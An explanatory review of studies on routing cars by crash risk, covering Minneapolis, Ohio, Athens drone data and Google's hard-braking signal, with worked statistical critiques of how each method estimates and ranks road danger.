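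With β taken from the fastest route, setting α to 0.5 makes each one-in-a-million chance of a crash count as much as 51 seconds of driving. The compromise route ranks above the fastest route once that equivalent time exceeds 6.4 seconds, which corresponds to an α of only 0.11.

A fleet operator can use these figures to estimate how much extra driving it takes to avoid one crash. The compromise lowers the risk by 4.7 per million, so it would prevent one crash in about 213,000 such trips. At 30 seconds each, those trips would add about 1,770 hours of driving. The safest routes in the 100-trip test lower the risk by 4.3 per million but add 9.4 minutes per trip, or about 36,000 hours per crash avoided. If the true risks were four times as high, as the Ohio comparison might suggest, the compromise would add about 440 hours per crash avoided. Krumm and Horvitz do not report how many of the 100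 trips had a compromise this good.

The blended planner can also miss useful routes, whatever the value of α. Suppose a trip has three routes: 10 minutes with a crash risk of 10 per million, 12 minutes with 8, and 14 minutes with 5. The middle route beats the first only if avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth more than a minute of travel time, and beats the third only if it is worth less than 40 seconds. No value of α satisfies both conditions, so the planner never picks the middle route, even though it is the safest for a passenger who has only 12 minutes.

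### Routes judged by the score that chose them

The same model chose the routes and estimated all these reductions in risk. Krumm and Horvitz did not compare the routes with later crashes, and their test day falls within the period the training data came from. The test therefore shows that the planner can find routes with low predicted risk, but not that cars on those routes would crash less.

The predicted reduction is probably too large, even if the model overestimates risk as often as it underestimates it. Suppose three routes all have a true risk of 9 per million, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 per million. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which is usually one whose risk the model has underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculate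 that the best-looking of three equally good options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The chosen route would thus seem to have a risk of 7.3 per million, a 19% reduction, although all three routes are equally risky. With 30 options, the error grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and the apparent reduction to about 44%.

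This bias does not affect the fastest route, because the planner chose it by distance and speed limits, not by estimated risk. The comparison therefore favors the safest route. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same optimistic bias in data-based decisions in general and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

The size of the estimation errors determines how much of the Minneapolis result is real. In Smith and Winkler's calculation, if the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overrating falls to 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overrating falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The Minneapolis paper gives no error estimate for its routes. If estimates for whole routes were typically off by 1 per million, most of the drop in average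 risk from 8.9 to 4.6 per million would probably be real, but if they were off by 4, a large part of it could be an artifact.

Errors on different segments may not cancel out. *Low-Rank Denoising for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) points out that weather, congestion and demand affect many roads in a network at once. If 25 segments each have an independent error of 0.1 per million, the typical error for the route is 0.5 per million. If all 25 errors are in the same direction, the route's error is 2.5 per million. Such a shared error is likely if the model misjudges a whole class of road, such as residential streets. A cause that links crashes on different segments, such as a worn tire, matters much less, because with risks this small the route's risk stays very close to the sum of the segment risks.

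An engineer who knew the largest possible error in each segment's estimated crash probability could calculate a limit on how much worse the planner's route could be than the best one. Matsypura, Pan and Wang (2026) prove in *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* that the chosen route's true total exceeds the best route's by at most the sum of the possible errors on both routes. This is because errors can make the chosen route look safer, or the best route look more dangerous, by no more than the sum of the errors on that route's own segments. With 20 segments on each route and errors of up to 0.05 per million, the chosen route's crash probability could be at most 2 per million higher than the best route's, which is almost half of the average reduction in Minneapolis.

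One remedy is to evaluate the routes using crash data that was not used to choose them. For example, researchers could train the model on data from 2013 and 2014, then check whether the streets on its recommended routes had fewer crashes per vehicle in 2015. The 100 test trips are far too few for a direct count of crashes, since at the predicted risk they would produce about 0.0009 crashes in total.

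Another remedy is to pull extreme estimates toward the average for similar roads before choosing a route. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* describes the standard method in highway safety, which takes a weighted average of a road's own crash record and the average for its type. In the paper's example, roads of one type average four crashes a year, and that average gets a weight of 5/9. By the same formula, a road of that type with no crashes in a year would get an estimate of 2.2 instead of zero. The planner is then less likely to choose a street because it had few crashes by chance.

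### Highways, severity and crowded detours

The missing highways may matter more than any of these statistical problems. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* reports an average of 1.6 crashes per million vehicle miles on interstates and about 5 on arterial roads. At those rates, a six-mile trip on arterials has a risk of about 30 crashes per million trips. A nine-mile trip with seven miles on an interstate and two on arterials has a risk of about 21. It is also a minute faster, assuming 60 mph on the interstate and 30 mph elsewhere. Without highways, the Minneapolis planner could not produce such a route, so some of the routes it rated safest may not be the safest in the city or the best compromise between safety and travel time.

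The model also counts every crash equally. Krumm and Horvitz suggest that later work could minimize deaths or serious injuries instead. That can change which road ranks as safer. For example, if one road has 10 crashes per million trips and 1% of them are serious, while another has 6 and 3% of them are serious, the second road has fewer crashes but almost twice as many serious ones.

The researchers also propose adding the risk of turns and merges. Their model assigns risk only to road segments, so it counts a left turn across oncoming traffic as no riskier than driving straight on. A route that the model rates safest could include many such turns if it zigzags through side streets.

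Krumm and Horvitz warn that if a navigation service sent many drivers onto the same segments, someone would have to monitor the effect on crashes there. The model's risk estimates come from traffic that was not following its routes. If a large fleet raised traffic on a side street from 100 vehicles an hour to 300, the old estimate could be wrong for both the fleet and the people who live there.

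## Ohio: crash scores for a whole state in a routing engine

Krumm and Horvitz computed their routes for one city. In *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Skaug and Nojoumian (2026) scored roads across all of Ohio and loaded the scores into GraphHopper, an open-source routing engine. Like Al Najada and Mahgoub, they did the work at Florida Atlantic University. They have applied for a patent on the method.

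The method needs only a map, crash reports with locations, and traffic counts for some of the roads. The Ohio reports cover 3.3 million crashes from January 2013 to February 2025. Each road gets a single score for all hours and all weather, so the engine can load the scores in advance without knowing when a car will reach each road. In a test of 1,120 route calculations, the engine took an average of 3.5 milliseconds per request, the same as in its standard configuration.

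### From crash reports to a risk score

Ohio's road inventory has 418,329 segments, but only 30% of them had a traffic count. Skaug and Nojoumian estimated the rest with boosted decision trees, much as Krumm and Horvitz did in Minneapolis. The estimates had an R² of 0.92, but this again mostly reflects accuracy on busy roads, and they missed the true count by an average of 121%. Training the model on the logarithm of traffic reduced that error to 65%, and the paper suggests this kind of change for later versions.

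The crash rate of a segment is its number of crashes divided by the vehicle miles driven on it:

crash rate = crashes / (daily traffic × length × days)

This is the exposure correction from the Mill Road example. Without it, a safest-route model mostly steers cars away from busy roads. *Navigating Safer Car Routes Based on Measured Car Accidents* (2024) maps the density of recorded crashes across the United States and adds up the density along each route, so a busy highway scores badly even if it is safe. The model also divides the country into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, which is far too coarse to separate two parallel roads.

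Skaug and Nojoumian also calculate a second rate, in dollars per vehicle mile, that gives severe crashes more weight. It uses federal cost estimates for the five levels of the KABCO scale, on which police officers record the worst injury in a crash:

| Level | Cost per crash (2016 dollars) | Equivalent number of no-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| K: death | 11,295,400 | 949 |
| A: suspected serious injury | 655,000 | 55 |
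| B: suspected minor injury | 198,500 | 17 |
| C: possible injury | 125,600 | 11 |
| O: property damage only | 11,900 | 1 |

The last step converts a segment's crash rate into a percentile among roads of the same type, on a scale from 0 to 1. A residential street with a score of 0.7 has a higher crash rate than 70% of residential streets. The equation for this step uses the unweighted crash rate, though the abstract describes the rates as weighted by severity. If the program follows the equation, the dollar weights have no effect on the routes.

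### One segment through the formula

The engine then raises the cost of each segment according to its score:

cost = base cost / (1 − k × p)

Here *p* is the percentile and *k* sets how strongly the planner avoids risk. Suppose a half-mile segment carries 4,000 vehicles a day and had 27 crashes in the study period of about 4,440 days. Drivers covered 8.88 million vehicle miles on it, so its rate is 3.0 crashes per million vehicle miles. Suppose also that this rate gives it a *p* of 0.7 among roads of its type, and that its base cost is its driving time of 60 seconds. With *k* at 0.5, the cost is 60 / (1 − 0.35), or 92 seconds. With *k* at 1, it is 60 / 0.3, or 200 seconds.

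Suppose a parallel road has a score of 0.2. With *k* at 0.5, the planner takes that road if driving it takes less than 83 seconds, which is 23 seconds longer than the segment it avoids. With *k* at 1, the limit rises to 160 seconds, or 100 seconds longer. The worst road of each type would also have an infinite cost at *k* = 1. The paper does not state which value its test used.

The percentile equation gives a road with 27 crashes the same score whether or not one of them killed someone. The crashes cost 3.6 cents per vehicle mile if they all caused only property damage, and $1.31, about 36 times as much, if one was fatal.

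The engine applies the score through a setting called priority. GraphHopper's documentation shows how this setting steers routes away from certain roads without changing their travel times, so the car's ETA stays realistic. But the score measures crashes per mile and scales a routing weight measured in minutes, so a slower road gets a larger penalty per mile for the same score. With *k* at 1, a score of 0.5 doubles a segment's weight, adding one minute to the weight of a mile at 60 mph and two minutes to that of a mile at 30 mph.

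### The 56 commutes

For the test, Skaug and Nojoumian took census data on commuting into the most populous county of each of Ohio's 15 metropolitan areas from a neighboring county. They kept 56 pairs of districts with many commuters and reasonably reliable numbers. Each trip ran between the tallest buildings in the two districts, on the assumption that these would be apartment blocks or large workplaces. They then compared GraphHopper's default route with the risk-aware one:

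| | Mean | Median | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average risk score (%) | 22.5 | 10.8 | 0 | 45.0 | −1.7 to 73.3 |
| Extra distance (meters) | 369 | 35 | 0 | 536 | −4,269 to 6,466 |
| Extra time (seconds) | 142 | 21 | 0 | 319 | −85 to 915 |

The mean fall in the score is twice the median because a few trips improved a great deal. At least a quarter of the trips did not improve, probably because many of them had no better route. The average delay of 142 seconds is a 9% increase in travel time, according to *Advancing Road Safety Through Data Integration, Location Accuracy, and Risk-Based Route Optimization* (Skaug, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the same method. The 45% and the 319 seconds in the upper-quartile column may belong to different trips, so they do not show a typical trade-off between score and delay.

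Some of the published results conflict. The paper reports that 19 of the 56 routes became both safer and shorter. That would put the lower quartile for change in distance below zero, since 19 is about a third of 56. At least one risk-aware route was also 85 seconds faster than the default. Skaug and Nojoumian suggest that ordinary navigation may rely on outdated traffic assumptions, but the same engine calculated both travel times. More likely, the default route did not minimize time alone. GraphHopper, for example, has a setting that favors shorter roads. Part of the apparent advantage of risk-aware routing may therefore come from comparing it with a default route that was not the fastest available.

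As in Minneapolis, the planner's own risk data served to judge its routes, and no car drove them.

### Crash rates behind the percentiles

A percentile within a road type compares a road only with others of the same type. Average crash rates by type in the paper's appendix range from under 400 per million vehicle miles on some link roads to over 30,000 on "unclassified" roads, the map's label for minor through roads.

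These rates cannot be right as printed. The median for residential streets is 562 crashes per million vehicle miles, which would mean about seven crashes a year for someone driving 12,000 miles. The calculation probably left out the division by the number of days, 4,440. Dividing by it turns the motorway average of 5,286 into 1.2, not far from the 1.6 that *Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives for Ohio's interstates. An error of this kind inflates every rate by the same factor, so comparisons between roads still hold.

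The planner penalizes a residential street that scores 0.5 among roads of its type more than an unclassified road that scores 0.25 among its own, because the street's score is twice as high. But the appendix gives crash rates of 562 for the street's position and 915 for the unclassified road's, so the unclassified road has 63% more crashes per vehicle mile.

But the program may not have ranked each road type separately. If it had, the median road of every type would score about 0.5. In the paper's table, the median scores run from 0.06 to 0.81, and the main road types fall in the same order by median score as by median crash rate. A single ranking of all roads in the state would produce this pattern and would prevent the mistake with the unclassified road. Skaug's dissertation attributes the scores to a third method, "min-max normalization", which would keep the rates in proportion instead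 of ranking them.

Under either ranking, the score does not reflect how much crash rates differ between roads. A residential street at the upper quartile has a printed rate of 2,683, and one at the lower quartile has 172. A route split equally between two such streets averages 1,427, which is 2.5 times the rate of a route made up of median streets, yet both routes have an average score of 0.5 if streets are ranked within their type. The score can also understate an improvement. Moving from an upper-quartile street to a median one lowers the score by a third but the crash rate by 79%. The 22.5% in the Ohio test is a change in score, so the true change in crashes could be larger or smaller.

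The paper also averages the score over a route's distance, so a longer route does not count as more exposure. Compare two routes:

| Route | Length (km) | Average score | Length × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Detour | 15 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The detour lowers the average by 20% and raises the total by 20%. If the scores were proportional to crash rates, a car taking the detour would be more likely to crash. The difference between average and total probably had little effect on most of the Ohio trips, since the median route grew by only 35 meters, but it would matter if a high *k* led to long detours.

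### Roads without a score of their own

About 95% of the mapped network had no measured value, so each of those segments took the median score for its road type. This gap is less serious than it sounds because some of those segments are not roads for cars. But the segments with measured values include 12,097 footways and three sets of steps, probably because the software that matched the state's inventory to the map gave them the crashes and traffic of a road beside them.

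Filling gaps with a median lets the engine calculate a route anywhere, but it gives all unmeasured streets of the same type the same score. It can also make a route appear safer only because data are missing. Suppose a car leaves a measured road with a score of 0.70 for an unmeasured residential street. The engine gives the street the residential median of 0.48, so the score falls by 31%, but the street's actual crash rate could be well above or below that of the road the car left. Skaug and Nojoumian do not report how much of the average improvement came from switches like this. They suggest replacing the median with estimates from similar roads nearby.

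### Misplaced crashes and overstated injuries

A crash rate also depends on assigning each crash to the right road. Skaug and Nojoumian write that almost 27% of police reports give the wrong location, citing a literature review. That figure may come from a single British study. *How Accurate are Locations in Malaysian Accident Data?* (2018), by the same reviewers, Ahmed, Sadullah and colleagues, has a table that lists a British study with an error rate of 26.6%. The error rates in their survey range from 7% to 88%.

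There is better evidence for Ohio itself. In *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Intelligent Geospatial Data Validation and Correction* (2025), Skaug and Nojoumian checked 5,000 of the state's crash reports. Their program compared the police's coordinates with the transportation department's and looked up the intersection or milepost the officer had named. A language model also checked whether the officer's sketch matched the written account. The program found that 20.5% of the reports needed a new location. This shows that parts of a report disagreed, but nobody visited the sites to confirm which part was right.

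The routing test used the uncorrected locations because, according to Skaug, some of the original report files were unavailable and processing the full history would have taken too much computing. The dissertation argues that comparisons between routes should remain sound because the errors look random, but even random errors distort crash counts far more on quiet roads than on busy ones. Suppose a main road had 100 crashes and the street beside it had 5. If officers place 10 of the main road's crashes on the street, the main road's count falls by 10% while the street's triples. A route planner could then easily pick the wrong road.

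Police-recorded injury levels are unreliable too. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments* (Burdett, Bill and Noyce, 2022) compared police and medical records from 520 Wisconsin agencies. Officers had overstated 65% of the injuries they recorded as serious, with a range of 45% to 90% across agencies. New federal definitions in 2017 made no significant difference. Officers also understate some injuries. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (2019) found that some pedestrians had traumatic brain injuries although officers had seen only minor injuries or none.

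Variation between agencies is worse for ranking roads than the average error, because an error that was the same everywhere would change the order much less. If every overstated injury really belonged one level lower, a crash recorded as serious would be worth about $450,000 in the most accurate agency's area and $244,000 in the least accurate one's. Roads in the second area would look too dangerous by comparison. These errors can affect routes only if the severity weights enter the score. Skaug and Nojoumian propose downgrading some recorded injuries to see whether the recommended routes change.

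### Smoothing rates on quiet roads

Even with perfect records, a road with little traffic can have a very high or very low crash rate by chance. On Ohio's residential streets, the mean rate is 21 times the median, probably because a few segments with hardly any traffic have very high rates. Ranking the rates makes the numbers less extreme but still puts those segments at the top of the scale.

As a remedy, Skaug and Nojoumian suggest the empirical Bayes method described earlier, though they did not apply it in the test. The method takes a weighted average of a road's own crash rate and the typical rate for similar roads, giving the road's own rate more weight when there is more evidence about it. Suppose a quiet lane had one crash in 100,000 vehicle miles and a busy road had 100 in 10 million, so both have a rate of 10 per million. If similar roads average 3 per million and the lane's own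 rate gets a weight of 0.2, its smoothed rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. With a weight of 0.95, the busy road's smoothed rate is about 9.7. The planner would then avoid the busy road, where the evidence of danger is strong, and mostly disregard the single crash on the lane.

The paper also proposes giving recent years more weight. The score for a road rebuilt in 2020 still counts crashes from its old layout, and traffic during the pandemic was unusual.

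### When traffic follows the scores

All of these remedies improve estimates of how dangerous a road was with its past traffic. A navigation service that used the scores would change that traffic. Suppose a side street carries 200 vehicles an hour with a crash risk of 4 per million trips, and the main road carries 2,000 with a risk of 6. The planner sends 400 of the main road's cars down the side street. The result depends on how risk changes with traffic:

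| | Side street risk (per million trips) | Main road risk (per million trips) | Crashes in a million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the diversion | 4 | 6 | 12,800 |
| After, if risk stays constant | 4 | 6 | 12,000 |
| After, if risk rises in proportion to traffic | 12 | 4.8 | 14,880 |
| After, if crashes rise with traffic to the power 0.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 12,000 |

Using a fixed score means assuming the second row, where crashes fall by 6%. In the third row, each car meets more vehicles it could hit, so total crashes rise by 16% and the diverted cars face twice the risk they had on the main road. The last row uses the power from the simulation in *Beyond Empirical Bayes*. There the extra traffic makes each car on the side street safer, but the street still has more than twice as many crashes as before, which matters to its residents.

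Skaug and Nojoumian acknowledge that diverted traffic could make safe roads riskier. They propose recalculating the scores after traffic shifts, then recalculating the routes, and repeating until both stop changing. They did not do this for Ohio, and 56 separate trips would not have diverted enough cars to show the effect.

They argue that the risk-aware routes, which are only 369 meters longer on average, seem to avoid dramatic diversions through residential neighborhoods. Length is weak evidence for that, because a route through a neighborhood can be shorter than the main road. GraphHopper recorded the type of every road on each route, so they could have checked directly by counting the miles on residential streets.

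For large-scale use, the paper suggests keeping cars away from schools at certain hours and adding a penalty once traffic on a road exceeds a set capacity. Each street would need its own limit, and a street may stop being the safer choice at traffic levels far below what it can carry.

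## Athens and Google: near misses and hard braking in place of crashes

The Ohio scores rank roads by their own crash records, but most road segments have too few crashes to be ranked this way. Yang and Bian (2026), in *Hard-Braking Events Sample Data Evaluation*, divided Georgia's interstates, freeways and arterial roads into 158,400 segments of at most 200 meters. In one week of November 2024, 2% of these segments had a collision between vehicles. From October to December, only 17% did.

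Small counts can also put roads in the wrong order. Suppose one street averages one crash a year and another, with the same traffic, averages two. In any given year, the safer street has an 18% chance of having more crashes than the other and a 21% chance of having the same number. If another event happened 100 times as often as crashes on each street, the safer street would almost never have more of those events in a year.

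Crash records are also late and incomplete. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a crash can't inform any decision until someone has reported it and matched it to a location. A dangerous pattern, such as drivers misjudging gaps at an intersection, can persist for years before it causes enough crashes to stand out. The minimum damage that makes an injury-free crash reportable also varies by state, from $500 to $2,000, according to *Connected Vehicle Data Validation* (2022).

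Researchers therefore use surrogate measures in place of crashes. Researchers in Athens used near misses between vehicles, and Google uses hard braking. Either can provide enough events within days or weeks to rank streets, but the ranking helps a route planner only if streets with more of these events also have more crashes.

### Ten drones over Athens

The Swiss university EPFL flew ten drones over central Athens for 2.5 hours each morning from Monday to Friday. They filmed 1.3 square kilometers with about 100 busy intersections and recorded the paths of nearly half a million vehicles. *Real-time safest route identification* (Ghoul, Sayed and Fu, 2023) used these paths to estimate how crash risk on each street changed over time.

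Such a study must first define a near miss. Salah and colleagues describe a hierarchy that researchers commonly use. Vehicles interact constantly in normal traffic. Some interactions become conflicts, in which the vehicles come close to colliding, and a near miss is a conflict that passes a set threshold of severity.

One common measure of severity is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither driver reacted. A car 20 meters behind a truck and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers often count anything below 1.5 seconds as critical. When vehicles' paths cross, they can instead measure post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Measuring this doesn't require predicting anyone's movements, but the result comes too late to warn either driver. Salah and colleagues conclude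 that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict.

### How extreme value theory gets from near misses to crashes

A count of near misses is only a risk score. Ghoul and colleagues turned it into a crash probability using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers also use the theory to estimate the size of a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river levels.

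In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar model to traffic that Waymo's cars had recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They calculated the time to collision for each pair of vehicles ten times a second, assuming that both would hold their current steering and acceleration. They kept only the shortest time in each 20-second block and made it negative, so that closer calls have higher values and a crash has a value of zero.

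They then fit a curve to these values, the generalized extreme value distribution. According to this curve, the probability that the closest call in a block has a value of at most *x* is

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the typical value, σ the spread, and ξ the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rarer. The crash risk for one block is 1 − G(0), the probability that the time to collision reaches zero. The data may contain no crashes, so this probability is an extrapolation.

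The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose the typical closest call is 3 seconds, so μ is −3, and σ is 0.3 seconds:

| Shape (ξ) | Blocks with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds (per 1,000) | Predicted crashes (per million blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 301 |

In 1,000 blocks, the first and last curves differ by only eight near misses, but their crash predictions differ by a factor of about 300. A short recording can easily contain a few more or fewer near misses by chance. Some versions of the method keep every value beyond a threshold instead of one per block, and their predictions also depend on the threshold chosen. *Quantifying and Mitigating Uncertainty in Crash Risk Prediction for Road Safety Analysis*, a University of Waterloo thesis, finds that the length of data collection and the choice of threshold both add significant uncertainty, which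 researchers often leave out of their results.

A hierarchical Bayesian model reduces this problem by assuming that the values of μ, σ and ξ at different sites come from a common distribution, so a site with few near misses gets estimates close to those of the other sites. Empirical Bayes does much the same for crash rates on quiet roads. The model of Anis and colleagues also lets μ and σ change with the vehicles' speed and acceleration, so the estimated risk can vary from moment to moment. It improved a standard measure of fit by 6% to 11% over simpler versions, but that measure only assesses how well the curve fits the near misses, not whether the predicted crashes happen.

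The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is a more extreme case of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when two drivers misjudge a gap and narrowly miss each other, since a slightly worse misjudgment would have caused a collision. It is less plausible when a driver falls asleep, because that driver may have no near misses before the crash.

### The safest routes in Athens

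Ghoul and colleagues compared the safest and fastest routes between pairs of points in a grid of 102 intersections. They added up the risk along each route, weighted by how long a driver would be exposed to it, so ten minutes in a queue on a dangerous street counted for more than two minutes in free-flowing traffic.

On average, the safest routes were 22% safer than the fastest routes, and the fastest routes were 11% faster. In 23% of cases the fastest route was also the safest. If the averages count those trips as no change, the safest routes on the remaining trips were about 29% safer and took about 14% longer. The two routes shared 54% of their streets on average, so a typical detour replaced only part of the trip.

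The trade-off looks much better than in Minneapolis, where the safest routes had 47% less risk but took 69% longer, but the two results are hard to compare. The Athens drones recorded real speeds in rush-hour traffic, whereas Krumm and Horvitz calculated driving times from speed limits. The filmed area is also little more than a kilometer across, too small for a long detour.

In UBC News' *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers*, Ghoul suggests that the safety benefits of intermediate routes would far outweigh the extra time. Ghoul and colleagues propose finding these routes by giving safety an adjustable weight, much like the blended cost in Minneapolis.

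Footage of a small area over a few mornings can show that estimated risk differs between nearby streets and that the fastest route often isn't the one with the lowest estimated risk. But the footage doesn't cover nights or weekends, and the drones could not fully see some minor roads, which a detour might use. EPFL's list of recorded traffic includes cars, motorcycles, buses and trucks but not pedestrians, so a street where drivers often nearly hit pedestrians could look safe.

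The film is also too short to check the risk estimates against crashes. Each drone could fly for at most 25 minutes in every half hour, so the recordings total less than ten and a half hours. Even all of Minneapolis would have had only about seven reported crashes in that time. Researchers could test the ranking of the Athens streets against several years of police records. The published averages instead rely on the same risk estimates that the algorithm used to choose the routes, so they probably overstate the benefit, as in Minneapolis.

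"Real-time" routing would also need continuous monitoring, for which Salah and colleagues consider drones unsuited because of their short flights, the wind and airspace rules. They prefer roadside lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but one unit covers a radius of only about 100 meters. Even with one unit per intersection, the Athens grid would need 102. Self-driving cars could collect the data as they drive, and the Athens researchers planned to extend their work to Boston, where companies were testing such cars. However, Kamel notes in *Real-time safety and mobility assessment using extreme value theory modeling* that these vehicles are still so few that their data are scarce and unevenly spread.

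### How Google Maps uses hard braking

Google can cover far more roads because drivers use its map on their phones. In 2021 Google announced that Maps would start to favor routes with less hard braking. Maps predicts which of the fastest routes is least likely to involve hard braking, and recommends it if the arrival time is the same or almost the same. A much safer route that takes five minutes longer would probably not be recommended, though Google has not disclosed how much extra time it allows.

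A phone's sensors detect sudden deceleration, but they also react when someone drops the phone. Dicker (2021), in *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI*, explains that Google therefore also trains its models on trips where Maps runs on the car's own display, such as through Android Auto. These trips are fewer, but their data are much more accurate. The system also looks for causes of sudden braking, such as construction or low sun, so it could suggest another road at the time of day when drivers face the glare.

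Liu, Racz and colleagues (2022) tested a detector of this kind in *Smartphone-based Hard Braking Events Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services*. They trained a neural network on data from phones connected to cars, using the cars' sensors to identify the real braking events. The network's area under the precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.83 out of a possible 1. In their comparison, a simple rule based on GPS speed scored about 0.22, and one based on the phone's accelerometer scored about 0.005.

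Google expected the feature to prevent 100 million hard-braking events a year, but it does not appear to have since published a measured reduction in braking or any effect on crashes. The research it cited in 2021 came from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and was mainly about drivers. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* reports that hard braking was more useful than rapid starts for identifying high-risk drivers. That finding doesn't establish that a road where many people brake hard is dangerous for everyone who uses it.

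### Braking and crashes in California and Virginia

In January 2026, researchers at Google and several universities published *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), which directly tested the link between braking and crashes on individual roads. It compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 66,000 in Virginia. The crash records cover ten years and include about 1.7 million crashes on these segments. The braking data come from Android Auto and cover only September 2025.

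*Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines hard braking as a deceleration of more than 3 meters per second squared. At that rate, a car going 30 mph stops in about 4.5 seconds and 30 meters. Li and colleagues corrected for exposure by dividing the number of events by the distance driven by the vehicles that could record them.

They found 18 times as many segments with braking events as with crashes. They plot the crash segments month by month, so they are probably comparing one month of braking with one month of crashes. Over ten years, many more segments would have had a crash.

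The average rates by road type show how loosely the two measures can be related:

| Road type | Crashes per million vehicle miles, California | Hard-braking events per million vehicle miles, California | Crashes per million vehicle miles, Virginia | Hard-braking events per million vehicle miles, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 7.54 | 30,000 | 6.82 | 20,000 |
| Arterial roads | 7.03 | 30,000 | 8.14 | 30,000 |
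| Highways with ordinary intersections | 6.20 | 20,000 | 6.44 | 2,000 |
| Controlled-access highways | 5.07 | 3,000 | 2.11 | 3,000 |

In California, local roads have ten times the braking rate of controlled-access highways but only 1.5 times the crash rate. Under the Minneapolis detour rule, a planner that measured risk by braking would accept a highway detour up to ten times as long as the local route, although the crash rates justify only 1.5 times. In Virginia, highways with ordinary intersections have less hard braking than controlled-access highways but three times the crash rate, so the planner would choose the more dangerous type of road. The Virginia figure of 2,000 may be a misprint for 20,000, which would match California. Even if it is, braking rates are safer to use for comparing roads of the same type than roads of different types.

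Nobody can simply convert the 100 million avoided braking events into avoided crashes, because the number of braking events per crash varies widely from one setting to another. The table implies about 4,300 braking events per crash on California's arterial roads but about 600 on its controlled-access highways. A 2025 report, *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network*, cites about 147 per crash in work zones. Depending on the ratio used, the 100 million events would correspond to between 23,000 and 680,000 crashes. The ratio also differs between peak hours, quieter hours and nighttime, according to *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure*.

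### The regression and the size of the effect

To separate the effect of braking from that of road type, Li and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts. It predicts the number of crashes on a segment as

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The first three terms are the exposure. Each *x* is a feature of the segment, and its β measures how strongly that feature is related to the crash rate. Crash counts vary around their predicted values more than independent random events would. The negative binomial model allows for this extra variation, which the simpler Poisson regression does not.

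Besides the braking rate, the published coefficients cover road type, the number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, ramps and how much the road turns. The abstract also mentions speed and slope as controls, but the coefficient table includes neither.

The coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate is 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice the braking rate of an otherwise similar one has about 17% more crashes per vehicle mile in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. With ten times the braking rate, the differences are 70% and 5%.

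Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a very small effect can be. For a route planner in California, an extra 5% is hardly worth a detour. A ramp is far more informative there, since it is associated with about 3.5 times the crash rate. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap between the states. Whatever the cause, a planner could not apply the relationship from one state to another.

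Their example of a dangerous place is a merge between Highways 101 and 880 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has had a crash about every six weeks for ten years. Its hard-braking rate is around 70 times the average for California freeways and in the top 1% of all segments in the state. Arora and Li present this as evidence that braking data can find such places without a decade of crash reports. But it is a single example that the researchers picked for its high crash rate. With California's coefficient, a braking rate 70 times higher raises the predicted crash rate by only 9%, much less than the ramps do.

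Even with this much data, an absence of hard braking on a quiet road is not good evidence that the road is safe. Segments with no hard braking had a slightly higher crash rate than those with the lowest positive braking rates. Li and colleagues explain that the segments with none usually had too little traffic for any hard braking to show up in the month.

The month of braking data also came after most of the crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their result to causes that change little over the years, such as the layout of the road. The study is therefore better evidence for a fixed map of risky segments than for the hour-by-hour warnings about sun glare that Dicker described.

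### Tests in Georgia and New Jersey

Two other studies in March 2026 found the same association with different data. Yang and Bian, at the University of Georgia, evaluated a week of braking data that a vendor had offered to the state's transportation department. Their memo is on the website of StreetLight Data, a company that sells traffic data. They ranked 158,400 road segments by braking and by crashes, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.16 with one week of crashes and 0.36 with three months, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

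The correlation was much higher, between 0.80 and 0.97, among whole counties grouped by similar social conditions. This is of little use for routing, because a county with more traffic will have more of both events. The segment figures have the same weakness, since they compare event counts without dividing by traffic.

Yang and Bian then fitted a negative binomial regression that controlled for traffic, speed, road geometry and weather. Roads with twice as many braking events had about 41% more crashes. Adding braking improved the model's fit (McFadden pseudo-R²) from 0.128 to 0.160, so braking added information that the other data lacked, though most of the variation remained unexplained. The effect may be larger than Google's partly because Yang and Bian used the number of braking events instead of the rate. If the traffic estimate for a road is too low, a high braking count partly reflects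 the missing traffic, and the regression attributes to braking some crashes that are due to traffic volume.

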